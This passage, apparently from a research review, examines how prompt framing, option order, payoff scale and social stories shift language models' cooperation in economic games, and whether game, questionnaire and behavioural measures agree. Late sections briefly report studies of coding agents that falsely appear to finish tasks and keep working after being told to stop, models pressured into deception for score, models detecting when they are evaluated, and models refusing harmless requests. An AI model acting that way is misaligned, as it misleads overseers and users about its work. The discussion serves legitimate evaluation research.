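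The answer format can also change the result. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models to make five decisions from four economic games. Giving the models a list of 21 options instead of asking for a number produced a statistically significant change in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. In most of the games, the list also removed options, because it went up in steps of five. The count doesn't show how large the changes were. In one game, GPT-4o's baseline offer was exactly $50 every time, so even a small shift is statistically significant.

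### The order of the options

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, gave three models short stories based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each model read every story twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their decision in 15% of the stories and GPT-4o in 21%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but not all of them can be, because the models usually cooperated less when the cooperative option came second. For GPT-4o, the drop exceeded 30 points in five of the 60 kinds of story.

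Sensitivity to order is easier to defend in a coordination game, where two players who can't communicate succeed only by choosing the same option. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models succeeded 85% of the time with the options in their original order and 10.5 percentage points less often when the order was random. They take this as a sign that models partly rely on the options' position instead of their meaning. But if both players see the same list, picking the first option is a sensible way to coordinate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the order gives the players nothing useful, so sensitivity to it is an error.

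### The social story

The largest published differences come from stories about who the players are. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues did not run any models themselves. They read cooperation rates off the charts in a 2024 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, who had described the same four games either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. Each rate comes from 300 runs:

| Game | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | Llama 2, business | Llama 2, friends |
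|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.0% | 98.7% | 3.3% | 91.3% |
| Chicken | 0.0% | 99.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% |
| Stag hunt | 81.7% | 99.7% | 56.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's delight | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% |

In chicken, both players do worst if neither gives way. In prisoner's delight, a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. GPT-4's choices in the business story therefore follow the incentives closely. In the story about friends, it cooperated at least 98.7% of the time in all four games, so the payoffs hardly affected its choices. Whether GPT-4 passed a test of sensitivity to incentives would depend on which of the two stories the test used.

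The study's headline result is that the friends story raised cooperation by 0.307. The average difference across the three models (the third was GPT-3.5) and four games was 0.438, or about 44 percentage points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues multiplied it by 0.7 to check that their conclusion would survive a large reduction. A bigger weakness is that the 300 runs repeated a single version of each story, so they can't show how GPT-4 would respond to other stories about friends.

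Robinson and Burden used many more stories. They combined ten topics, real or imaginary settings and three relationships between the characters (allies, enemies or neutral), and had Llama 3.3 write 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%, while Llama's rates were 54% and 40%. Llama's cooperation rate also varied by topic, from 26% in stories about sport to 75% in stories about present-day global politics.

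Some other differences are harder to explain. Cooperation rates were nearly the same overall in real and imaginary settings, but in stories about allies in fifth-century global politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in the real setting and 37% in the imaginary one. The stories described outcomes without giving payoff numbers, so the models had to judge how good or bad each outcome was. Changing the topic may therefore have changed the perceived payoffs as well as the social setting.

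A simple statistical model could predict many of the choices from the topic, relationship, setting and option order. Given one cooperative and one uncooperative choice, it correctly identified the cooperative one 78% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. Using the story's full text raised the highest figure to 89%. So most of the variation was not random. But predictable choices can still be mistaken, and one of the four predictors was the order of the options.

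In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) disguised a different game, a version of the dictator game. The model decides what share of a sum to offer another player and keeps everything if that player refuses, so a purely selfish model would offer nothing. Most of the models tested offered close to half. When they presented the same choice as a currency trade, in which the model could offer a buyer a discount, offers moved towards zero. They found their disguises through much trial and error, so the results show that a change of story can make models act selfishly, but they don't show how often an ordinary change would.

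The model's role mattered too. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% when Cook and colleagues asked it to advise the player dividing the money, but offered about 45% when they asked it to be that player. The size of the sum made no meaningful difference.

### The size and display of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is the cleanest of these tests, because standard theory predicts no effect. Preferences over outcomes, best replies and Nash equilibria all stay the same. Han and colleagues had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with the payoffs multiplied by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. They ran the games in five languages and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", for a total of 10,000 games. The last two columns below show how many percentage points more often a model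 cooperated under the cooperative instruction than under the selfish one. "Small payoffs" means no payoff exceeded 1.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Effect of instruction, small payoffs | Effect of instruction, larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
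| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Even if scale had no effect, the lowest and highest of ten rates would differ by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times, and gaps as large as the real ones almost never appeared. The rates changed most when the payoffs were small. In experiments with people, by contrast, the size of the stakes usually has a modest effect.

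GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated more as the payoffs rose, which a fixed preference for cooperating doesn't explain. Such a preference could justify a fall in cooperation, because the story and the instruction don't grow with the payoffs. A player might follow the preference when defecting gains only 0.02 points and abandon it when defecting gains 2,000.

The reversed instructions suggest that models may have misread the penalties in this game as points to win. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both chose Option B and 6 if both chose Option A. If they chose differently, the one who chose A got 0 and the other got 10. Option B was therefore the cooperative choice. If the numbers were points, however, B would earn a player more whatever the other player did, and both would do better if both chose A than if both chose B. A model that misread the penalties and tried to be selfish would choose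 B, which the researchers count as cooperation, and one that tried to cooperate would choose A. All five models showed this pattern when the payoffs were small, and Qwen and Grok also showed it when the payoffs were larger.

Han and colleagues don't establish the cause, and they suggest other possible causes, such as the rarity of small decimals in training text and differences in how companies train their models. Their checks confirm that the program scored the options correctly, but not that the models understood them. Asking each model which option gives the shorter sentence would directly test whether it misread the penalties. If the models did misread them, much of what the study recorded as cooperation was an attempt to defect.

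Cooperation rates and their sensitivity to scale varied with the language of the prompt, but the prompts were not exact translations. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties and then told the player to maximise a reward. Comparisons between scales within one language are still sound, but differences between languages may come from the wording. In the public goods games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, contributions fell faster in Vietnamese than in English, though each model had only six to ten runs.

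*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that multiplying prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 3 or 10 had no qualitative effect on what models chose when they knew how similar their partner was to them. This is compatible with the scaling result, because Han and colleagues also found no consistent pattern across models when they raised payoffs above their original size. A researcher who tests only larger payoffs could easily miss the effect of scaling.

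Showing the payoffs can affect models' choices as much as changing them. Cobben and colleagues wrote 1,535 high-stakes stories based on six types of game. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The original stories described the outcomes in words. Adding the payoff numbers to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models, and reduced choices that maximised the players' total payoff by 10.6 points. Those payoff-maximising choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and a few other models, barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

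When the researchers then removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose defection, the equilibrium action, in 91.2% of prisoner's dilemmas. They had defected only about half the time when given the stories without numbers. A cooperation rate measured with bare payoff tables may therefore greatly understate how often the same models cooperate when given a story.

### Do the findings conflict?

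Format and payoffs can affect cooperation, not just social stories. Ye and colleagues also compared a standard description of the game with one in moral terms and one that stressed risk. The largest differences were 19.3 points for GPT-5.2, 9.0 for Gemini, 8.8 for DeepSeek and 3.3 for Claude Haiku. For every model except DeepSeek, the format of the persona mattered more than the moral or risk framing. Multiplying the payoffs, which adds no story, changed Grok's cooperation rate by 63.6 points. These results don't fit the explanation that models ignore surface wording and respond to social stories, although it would reconcile Kumar and colleagues' result with the effect of the friends story.

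The effect of a change may depend on whether the new text gives the model a cue about what to do. A persona, a suggested number and a friendly partner can all be cues, while "please" is not. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and it wouldn't have predicted the effect of scale. Researchers can't yet assume that a type of change is harmless without testing it on the model in question.

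A small average effect can also hide large changes in individual models. Kumar and colleagues estimated one effect for all their models together, so a rewording that raised cooperation in some and lowered it in others could appear to have little effect. When the payoff scale changed, cooperation rose in some models and fell in others, so the average rate across the five models varied by 15.4 points, less than the individual rates of three of them.

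### Measurement error or part of cooperativeness?

Suppose a model cooperates in 0% of business games and 98.7% of games between friends. If the difference is measurement error, a researcher should average over many stories, which gives about 49%. If the model is responding appropriately to two kinds of relationship, she should report the two rates separately, because the average doesn't describe its behavior in either.

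The case for treating a shift in a model's behavior as error is strongest when the change that caused it has no social meaning. No norm of fairness requires a player to cooperate more when the cooperative option comes first or when the payoffs are in dollars instead of cents. The same is true when a persona is written in a different format, provided both versions describe the same person. Ye and colleagues treat such sensitivity as a sign that a result depends on how the researcher built the experiment.

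Social stories are different because people respond to them too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues chose their two stories partly because of an experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when its name suggested a community than when it suggested a market. People usually expect generosity from friends but not from strangers trading currency, and someone who treated friends, rivals and clients identically would not seem especially cooperative. An adviser's job is to serve the client, so Llama 4 Scout's advice to keep nearly all the money may be consistent with its own generous offers.

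A payoff table also leaves out much of what a story contains. In the autonomous weapons story, the two states are the players, but civilians would suffer from an arms race. The table's four pairs of numbers cover only the states' payoffs. A model that limits the weapons in the story but defects in the table may be giving weight to people the table omits.

Even so, a model may respond in the right direction for a shallow reason. Training text presumably contains many stories in which friends help each other, and a model could learn to cooperate whenever the word "friend" appears. In an experiment, that habit would look like sensitivity to social norms, but it would also let a dishonest partner exploit the model by calling itself a friend. GPT-4 cooperated almost every time in all four games between friends, which either the habit or sensitivity to social norms could explain.

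The evidence so far supports treating the effects of order, answer format and payoff scale as error, and treating the difference between allies and enemies as at least partly a real feature of how models cooperate. Whether an effect counts as error also depends on what the researcher claims. Ye and colleagues call a change relevant if it represents a meaningful condition of the behaviour under study. A story about friends is essential for testing a claim about cooperation in general, but irrelevant if the claim is only about anonymous strangers.

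### Evidence that would decide

A researcher could start by writing many versions of each story. If a model cooperates in nearly all of 50 stories about friends and in few of 50 about business rivals, the relationship is probably driving its choices. If its cooperation rate varies as much among the stories about friends as between the two groups, the wording is probably driving them instead. Robinson and Burden come close to this design with 100 stories per combination, but the stories don't state payoffs, so a researcher can't separate the effect of the relationship from that of the perceived stakes.

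A researcher could also ask people who haven't seen the results how appropriate cooperation is in each situation. A model that responds to social norms should cooperate more in the situations these people rate higher, including unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's drop from 98% to 37% in the fifth-century stories would be evidence that it doesn't respond to social norms, unless the raters also thought cooperation was less appropriate in an imaginary setting.

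Varying the payoffs within each story would show whether they still affect the model's choices. People help friends more readily than strangers, but there is usually a limit to what they will give up. If a model cooperates with a friend when it loses 2 points by doing so but refuses when it would lose 2,000, its choice depends on both the relationship and the payoffs. If it cooperates however many points it loses, it may be responding only to the word "friend".

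A story might also affect cooperation by changing what the model expects its partner to do. A researcher could test this by telling the model that its partner has already cooperated. If the gap in cooperation between friends and business rivals disappears, the story mainly changed the model's expectations. If the gap remains, the model treats the two relationships differently even when it knows what its partner has done.

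## Whether different measures of cooperation agree

A model could cooperate in one game however the game is worded, and still not cooperate in others. If cooperativeness is a general tendency, models that cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma should also give more in other games, and perhaps describe themselves as more cooperative. Researchers first looked for this kind of agreement in people, and their results show how much to expect.

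### The cooperative phenotype

*Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype' that is Domain General and Temporally Stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014) reports a study in which 576 people played one round each of a public goods game, both roles of a trust game, and a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with a stranger who has no say. The same people also played several games about punishing others. Factor analysis put the cooperation decisions on one factor and the punishment decisions on another. If the cooperation decisions had correlated only because people made them in the same study, the punishment decisions should have correlated with them too. The researchers concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to give something up to benefit others, though they accepted that each game also involves its own motives.

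Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Most of them belonged to a representative Norwegian panel, and a few were picked at random to receive real money for their choices. The correlations were positive but small:

| Country | Games compared | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
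| Norway | Dictator and public goods | 605 | 0.22 |
| Norway | Public goods and prisoner's dilemma | 456 | 0.13 |
| Norway | Dictator and prisoner's dilemma | 915 | 0.05 |
| United States | Dictator and public goods | 582 | 0.31 |
| Austria | Dictator and public goods | 320 | 0.13 |
| Sweden | Dictator and public goods | 199 | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that the two games share about 5% of their variance. The prisoner's dilemma, the game researchers most often give to language models, correlated least with the others, and its correlation with the dictator game was indistinguishable from zero. The Norwegians played the prisoner's dilemma about four months after the other two games, so some of the disagreement comes from people changing over time. Even two dictator games played four months apart had a correlation of only 0.25, though the later one included a chance of punishment.

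Reigstad and her co-authors also report that 70.8% of people were highly stable, meaning that their average choice moved by less than a third of the scale between the two dates. But about 55% would have passed the same test if everyone had picked a random amount between nothing and everything each time. The difference between people who gave nothing and people who gave everything is better evidence of stability. Norwegians who gave nothing in either of the first two games cooperated about 30% of the time four months later, compared with about 60% for those who had given everything.

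Games can also agree because they share laboratory features, such as free money and anonymous partners the players won't meet again. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* by comparing players' behavior in games with the opinions of their friends and relatives. They had 276 people in Miami play six rounds each of the dictator game and both roles of the trust game. After removing the noise between rounds, they found correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 between the games.

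These correlations are higher than Reigstad's partly because noise weakens any observed correlation. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of two measures, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

In the Miami data, reliability was 0.91 for six rounds of the dictator game and 0.92 for six rounds of returning money in the trust game. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.63 and 0.66 for a single round. A true correlation of 0.56 would therefore be measured as 0.36 in a study with one round of each game. Single-round studies underestimate the correlation between games, but noise of this size can't reduce a strong correlation to 0.05.

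McAuliffe and his co-authors then isolated what the three decisions had in common. This general factor correlated 0.14 to 0.21 with participants' questionnaire ratings of how altruistic, trusting and trustworthy they were, and 0.17 to 0.33 with the ratings 587 acquaintances gave them. These correlations are weak, but the laboratory setting alone cannot easily explain them, since the acquaintances had never seen the games. When 200 participants played again at least a week later, only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, at 0.24 with acquaintances' ratings of trustworthiness. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience changes what the games measure. The evidence is clearest for trust, whose correlation with self-reports fell from 0.21 to zero, while the smaller drop for altruism could be due to chance. If experience does matter, language models may resemble the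 returning players, because their training data includes descriptions of these games.

People can behave consistently and still produce low correlations between measures of cooperation. In *Humans Display a Reduced Set of Consistent Behavioral Phenotypes in Dyadic Games* (2016), Julia Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had 541 people play many two-player games with different payoffs, then grouped the players by their patterns of choice. They found five groups, four of which followed a recognisable rule. "Optimists" went for the best possible payoff, and "pessimists" chose the option with the better worst case. An optimist cooperates in a stag hunt, by hunting the stag, and defects in chicken, by refusing to give way. A pessimist does the opposite. Among these two groups, cooperation in one game would predict defection in the other, even though each player followed a single rule.

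### Agreement between games across models

Affonso's 25 models show some of the same agreement. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model and had the lowest trust score, 0.03. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the four Claude models that were most cooperative, had the highest trust score, 0.66. In ultimatum games, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, Claude models offered 40% to 50% of the money, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The agreement at the extremes is encouraging, but it is little evidence of whether cooperation and trust scores rank the other models in the same order.

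It is less clear whether cooperation rates predict how hard a model bargains. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and tough bargaining are separate, because models playing one another demanded 32% to 51% of the sum regardless of their cooperation rates. But Affonso also reports that Claude models demanded 32% to 41% in one bargaining game and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that cooperative models may bargain more gently.

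The risk-taking scores also provide little evidence about whether the measures agree, since 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09. When nearly all models get the same score on a measure, it is unlikely to correlate with anything. A researcher who finds no relationship between two games should first check that the models' scores differ on both.

### Whether models do what they say

Questionnaires are much easier to run than games, and most research on the personality of language models uses them. They usually measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness is the closest to cooperativeness. Models tend to answer consistently, but *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that their self-described traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in five tasks.

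Zhao and colleagues found the same gap when they compared traits they had extracted from working agents' records with the models' questionnaire answers. Self-reported extraversion correlated just 0.07 with the "energetic" factor, its closest behavioural counterpart. Self-reported agreeableness correlated about 0.20 with the "responsible" factor, but in the wrong direction, so models with higher self-reported agreeableness used slightly less polite and inclusive language. Neither correlation was statistically significant. In people, the usual benchmark for the correlation between self-reported traits and matching behaviour is about 0.30.

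The p-value for extraversion (0.58) implies that about 65 models had both scores, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.31 for the correlation. A correlation as strong as the one found in humans is therefore barely possible. The "energetic" factor is also narrower than extraversion, since cheerful narration is only part of what psychologists mean by the term.

Perhaps the problem is that researchers wrote these questionnaires for people. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the answers produced five scales with reliabilities of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests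 and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the qualities these scales measure. Three language models each rated every reply except those from their own company's models.

Human raters and model judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. When Contreras measured the same tendency with two kinds of self-report, direct statements and short scenarios, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders.

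Results differed between people and model judges on one of the five scales, responsiveness, which covers how far a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Self-reports correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. If a single shared quality explained all three sets of scores, the second correlation should have been at least about 0.3, the product of 0.53 and the 0.59 correlation between model judges and people. The shortfall suggests that self-reports and model judges' ratings both reflect an idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share. But the evidence comes from one scale, the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.04 with no correction for multiple tests, and the shortfall below 0.3 could be chance. Anyone who checks a cooperation questionnaire against model judges should still have people rate some of the same behaviour.

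Questions about a specific task can predict behaviour better than general personality questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions correlated 0.22 with behaviour in the card game and 0.47 with sycophancy (going along with others' opinions). In an honesty task, the model's attitude correlated 0.67 with its behaviour. The average correlation was about 0.40, which is similar to results for people. Big Five personality scores predicted almost nothing in the same tasks. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. The researchers count this as a success because people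 who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal, but a prediction is easier to satisfy when a correlation in either direction counts as success.

An obvious explanation for the same-conversation result is that the model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias and honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single model, across 54 combinations of settings and instructions. A high correlation therefore means that a model shows more of a behavior in the settings where its questionnaire answers indicate more of it, not that the questionnaire can rank one model against another. None of the four tasks was a cooperation game.

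### Coherence in conversation

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested consistency in more detail, using a method they call Latent Profiling. They gave small open models invented identities, with details such as age, region and education, then surveyed each one privately about a topic. The survey measured how much the agent favored something, such as taxes or Coca-Cola over Pepsi, and how open it was to persuasion. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another model rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers used the survey answers and theories of how people discuss and persuade to predict how much each pair should agree.

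Two simple predictions held for most of the nine models tested. Agents agreed less when their preferences differed more, and more open agents agreed more. In the main example, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, agreement fell from 3.76 between agents with identical preferences to 1.90 between those with opposite ones. Four finer predictions each held for at most one model. Agreement averaged 4.8 between agents who both liked something, but only 2.6 between agents who both disliked it. Telling two opposed agents to take a firm stance made them agree slightly more. Among the most opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most, although they were predicted to agree the least.

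Some of these failures may be the judge's errors. It could score a conversation full of complaints about a drink as disagreement even when both speakers dislike the drink. Mooney and colleagues also measured agreement in conversation, not cooperation in a game, but their method would transfer easily. A researcher could ask a model privately how much it trusts a partner, how much it values the joint total and whether it expects the partner to defect, then check whether its moves follow from those answers. This would test the model's reasons for cooperating as well as how often it cooperates. If a model says it expects its partner to defect and cares only about its own points, but cooperates anyway, its answers don't explain its high cooperation rate.

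### Changing a model's personality

Telling a model to be agreeable can change its play completely, even though questionnaires predict so little. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, first gave a Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 20 times each. The three models then played 100 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against each of five fixed rules, including tit for tat, constant defection and random choice.

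The three models had nearly identical average agreeableness scores (4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 out of 5), but they played differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo often cooperated with partners who defected or chose at random. GPT-4o was more cautious with these partners. GPT-5 cooperated even less with random partners, and it frequently defected in the last round against partners who had cooperated. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation between agreeableness scores and cooperation.

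The researchers next put each model's own personality scores in its prompt. The models then cooperated as much as before or more. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o became easier to exploit, while GPT-5 almost always cooperated with partners who reciprocated, and its behavior towards constant defectors changed little. The researchers then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with anyone.

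The wording of the prompt explains much of this. The number came with a description. For high agreeableness, it described the model as "highly cooperative and trusting". For low agreeableness, it instructed the model to see itself as competitive and put its own interests first. The prompt also included an instruction to consider these traits when deciding, and the options in the game were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", so a model could follow the description just by picking the option with the matching word. The descriptions of the other four traits didn't mention cooperation or self-interest, so their smaller effect is unsurprising.

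Steering shows that a model can understand a description and act on it. If a model never cooperates when told to be selfish and nearly always cooperates when told to be trusting, the prompt strongly controls its behaviour. That is little evidence of how the model behaves without either description, which is what a claim about a standing trait depends on. If anything, a large steering effect is a reason to doubt that the trait will persist once a company adds its own instructions.

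The experiments have some value for validation because they show that play in the game changes in line with the ordinary meanings of "cooperative" and "selfish", which would not happen with a meaningless score. A harder test would use neutral option names and describe the person indirectly, for example as someone who forgives easily and is considerate to almost everyone. If cooperation still rose in several different games, the model would be applying a general idea of agreeableness instead of matching words.

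Results so far suggest that steering a model with a persona or an instruction often fails to change its behaviour as intended. Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving models a persona made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those self-reports. In the payoff experiments by Han and colleagues, telling models to be selfish even increased cooperation when the payoffs were small, possibly because the models misread the penalties.

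### Why factor analysis of models can mislead

Researchers who have scores from many games often use factor analysis to look for a general tendency to cooperate that underlies the scores. This method works well with hundreds of unrelated people, but it is less suited to language models because there are fewer of them and they are related to one another.

With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 before it is statistically distinguishable from zero, and a factor analysis uses all the correlations between the games at once. The effective sample is even smaller than 25 because models from the same company tend to behave alike. Suppose one company's four models all cooperate about 70% of the time and send about 60% of their money in a trust game, while another company's four models cooperate about 10% of the time and send about 10% of their money. The correlation across the eight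 models is close to 1 even if the two scores are unrelated within each company, because there are in effect only two independent observations, and any two points lie on a straight line. This may be happening in Affonso's data, where the company behind a model is the best predictor of both cooperation and trust.

A simple check is to leave out one model family at a time. When Contreras did this, most of the five scales barely changed. But without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity scale's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, on a measure where 0.95 or more counts as equivalent.

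Model size is harder to deal with because it affects almost everything a model does. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and parameter count explained about 47% of the variation in scores, so calling it general intelligence would be misleading. A first factor from a set of games could also partly reflect model size rather than cooperation.

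Kearns's structured capabilities model deals with this by including size explicitly. In a simplified form with one capability, the score $y_{ij}$ of model $j$ on task $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \lambda_i c_j + e_{ij}, \qquad c_j = w \log n_j + u_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the model's capability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the task depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is error specific to that task. The second equation splits the capability into a part that follows from the number of parameters, $n_j$, and a remainder, $u_j$, which can differ between models of the same size. The full version has five capabilities and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve, since no model can score above 100% and guessing keeps scores above zero.

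In this version the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes the original dominant factor to size, but a version in the same thesis with the S-shaped curve and no size term gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the size term, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved the measures of fit that penalize complexity, though it made the raw fit slightly worse. The structured model also predicted scores on unseen tasks better on average than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

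The idea of separating size still applies to cooperation, and a small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose two games correlate 0.60 across models, and each correlates 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The correlation that remains after accounting for size is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.70 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.70^2} \approx 0.22$$

Most of the apparent agreement between the games has disappeared. With 25 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.20 to 0.57, so the researcher couldn't tell whether any agreement was left.

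Companies usually keep the size of their leading models secret, so a researcher would often have to adjust for scores on a general ability test instead. She would also need to adjust for which company made each model, because a shared training method can make a family's scores rise together, just as size can. Either adjustment can remove some of the cooperativeness she wants to measure, as removing the effect of size would if larger models really are more cooperative. Reporting the correlation with and without the adjustments would show how much of the agreement depends on them.

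## Other explanations for cooperative play

A model's scores in several games could agree for reasons unrelated to cooperativeness. The model might misread all the games in the same way, or follow the same hint in every prompt. To distinguish each of these explanations from a tendency to cooperate, a researcher can look for a control, a changed version of the experiment in which the two explanations predict different choices.

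### Failing to work out the game

A model may cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because it fails to work out that defecting has a higher payoff. Cecilia Tilli, an associate director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this "strategic incompetence" and warns that it can give false reassurance. A later version that works out the payoffs correctly may stop cooperating.

A model that cooperates because it is confused about the payoffs should also sometimes defect in games where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. In games where defecting earns more, it should cooperate less when the prompt states the correct earnings for each option. A researcher can test this by adding those earnings to half of the games. The researcher can also ask the model what each pair of choices would earn, but should do so in a separate conversation, because asking in the same one could prompt a calculation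 that the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

A researcher can replace the model's partner with a program that chooses at random and whose points go to nobody. The model then has nobody to help and nobody who could return a favour, so any cooperation that remains probably comes from confusion or habit.

Tilli's claim that language models are not very strategic relies on a 2024 study, and newer models do better. In Affonso's games, even the small GPT-5 Nano identified defection as the dominant option. Confusion is still a plausible explanation when payoffs are hard to read. For example, some models may have mistaken prison terms for points.

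### Obeying the prompt

Companies train their models to follow instructions, and most game prompts at least hint at what to do. If following instructions explains a cooperation rate, the rate should change with the stated goal and hardly at all with the payoffs or the partner. Researchers can test this by combining several goals (own points, the joint total, no goal) with several payoff tables. The condition without a goal is the informative one, because the other two give the model an instruction to follow.

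Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026, studied five test environments, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt for that game gives the model a goal and pushes it hard to pursue it, to see whether the model will use deception to raise its score. This is a reasonable test of how far a model will go under pressure, but it provides little evidence of how the model would play without that pressure.

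A stricter control is to give the model an instruction that opposes the suspected tendency. *why do models task game* used this approach with coding agents that appeared to complete tasks they hadn't completed. Some agents kept optimising code after being told in the prompt that the request was closed and no more work was needed, which is hard to explain as obedience. Similarly, if a model understands the payoffs and keeps cooperating after being told to maximise its own points, obedience can't explain its cooperation.

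Whether agents cooperate out of obedience may not matter to a company that writes all their instructions, since it can tell them to cooperate. It matters more when the instructions don't mention partners, or when someone else writes them.

### Recalling a famous game

A model that has read thousands of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma may repeat their conclusions without working anything out. Tilli expects this to affect play in ways that might not carry over to more complex settings. If a model is relying on recall, it should play a game that only looks like the prisoner's dilemma the same way it plays the real one.

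Swapping the standard payoffs for joint cooperation and joint defection creates such a game. Joint cooperation now gives each player 1 point and joint defection gives each player 3, while a lone defector still gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player still scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but now both also do better if both defect. A model that cooperates gives up 4 points to give its partner 1 if the partner cooperates, or 3 points to give it 2 if the partner defects. Extreme generosity could explain that choice, but so could a remembered lesson that both players do better by cooperating, which is false in this game.

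This control is easier to interpret than putting the familiar payoffs in a new story, because it leaves the relationship between the players alone.

### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a game as a test might cooperate to look good. It might also defect, either because nothing in a simulation has consequences or because it treats the payoff table as an exam question with a textbook answer. The exam-question explanation would fit the high rates of defection that Cobben and colleagues found with bare payoffs. Recognition could therefore raise or lower cooperation, but either way a model's choices should change when its belief about the setting changes and the game stays the same.

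Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the usual measure for this task, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

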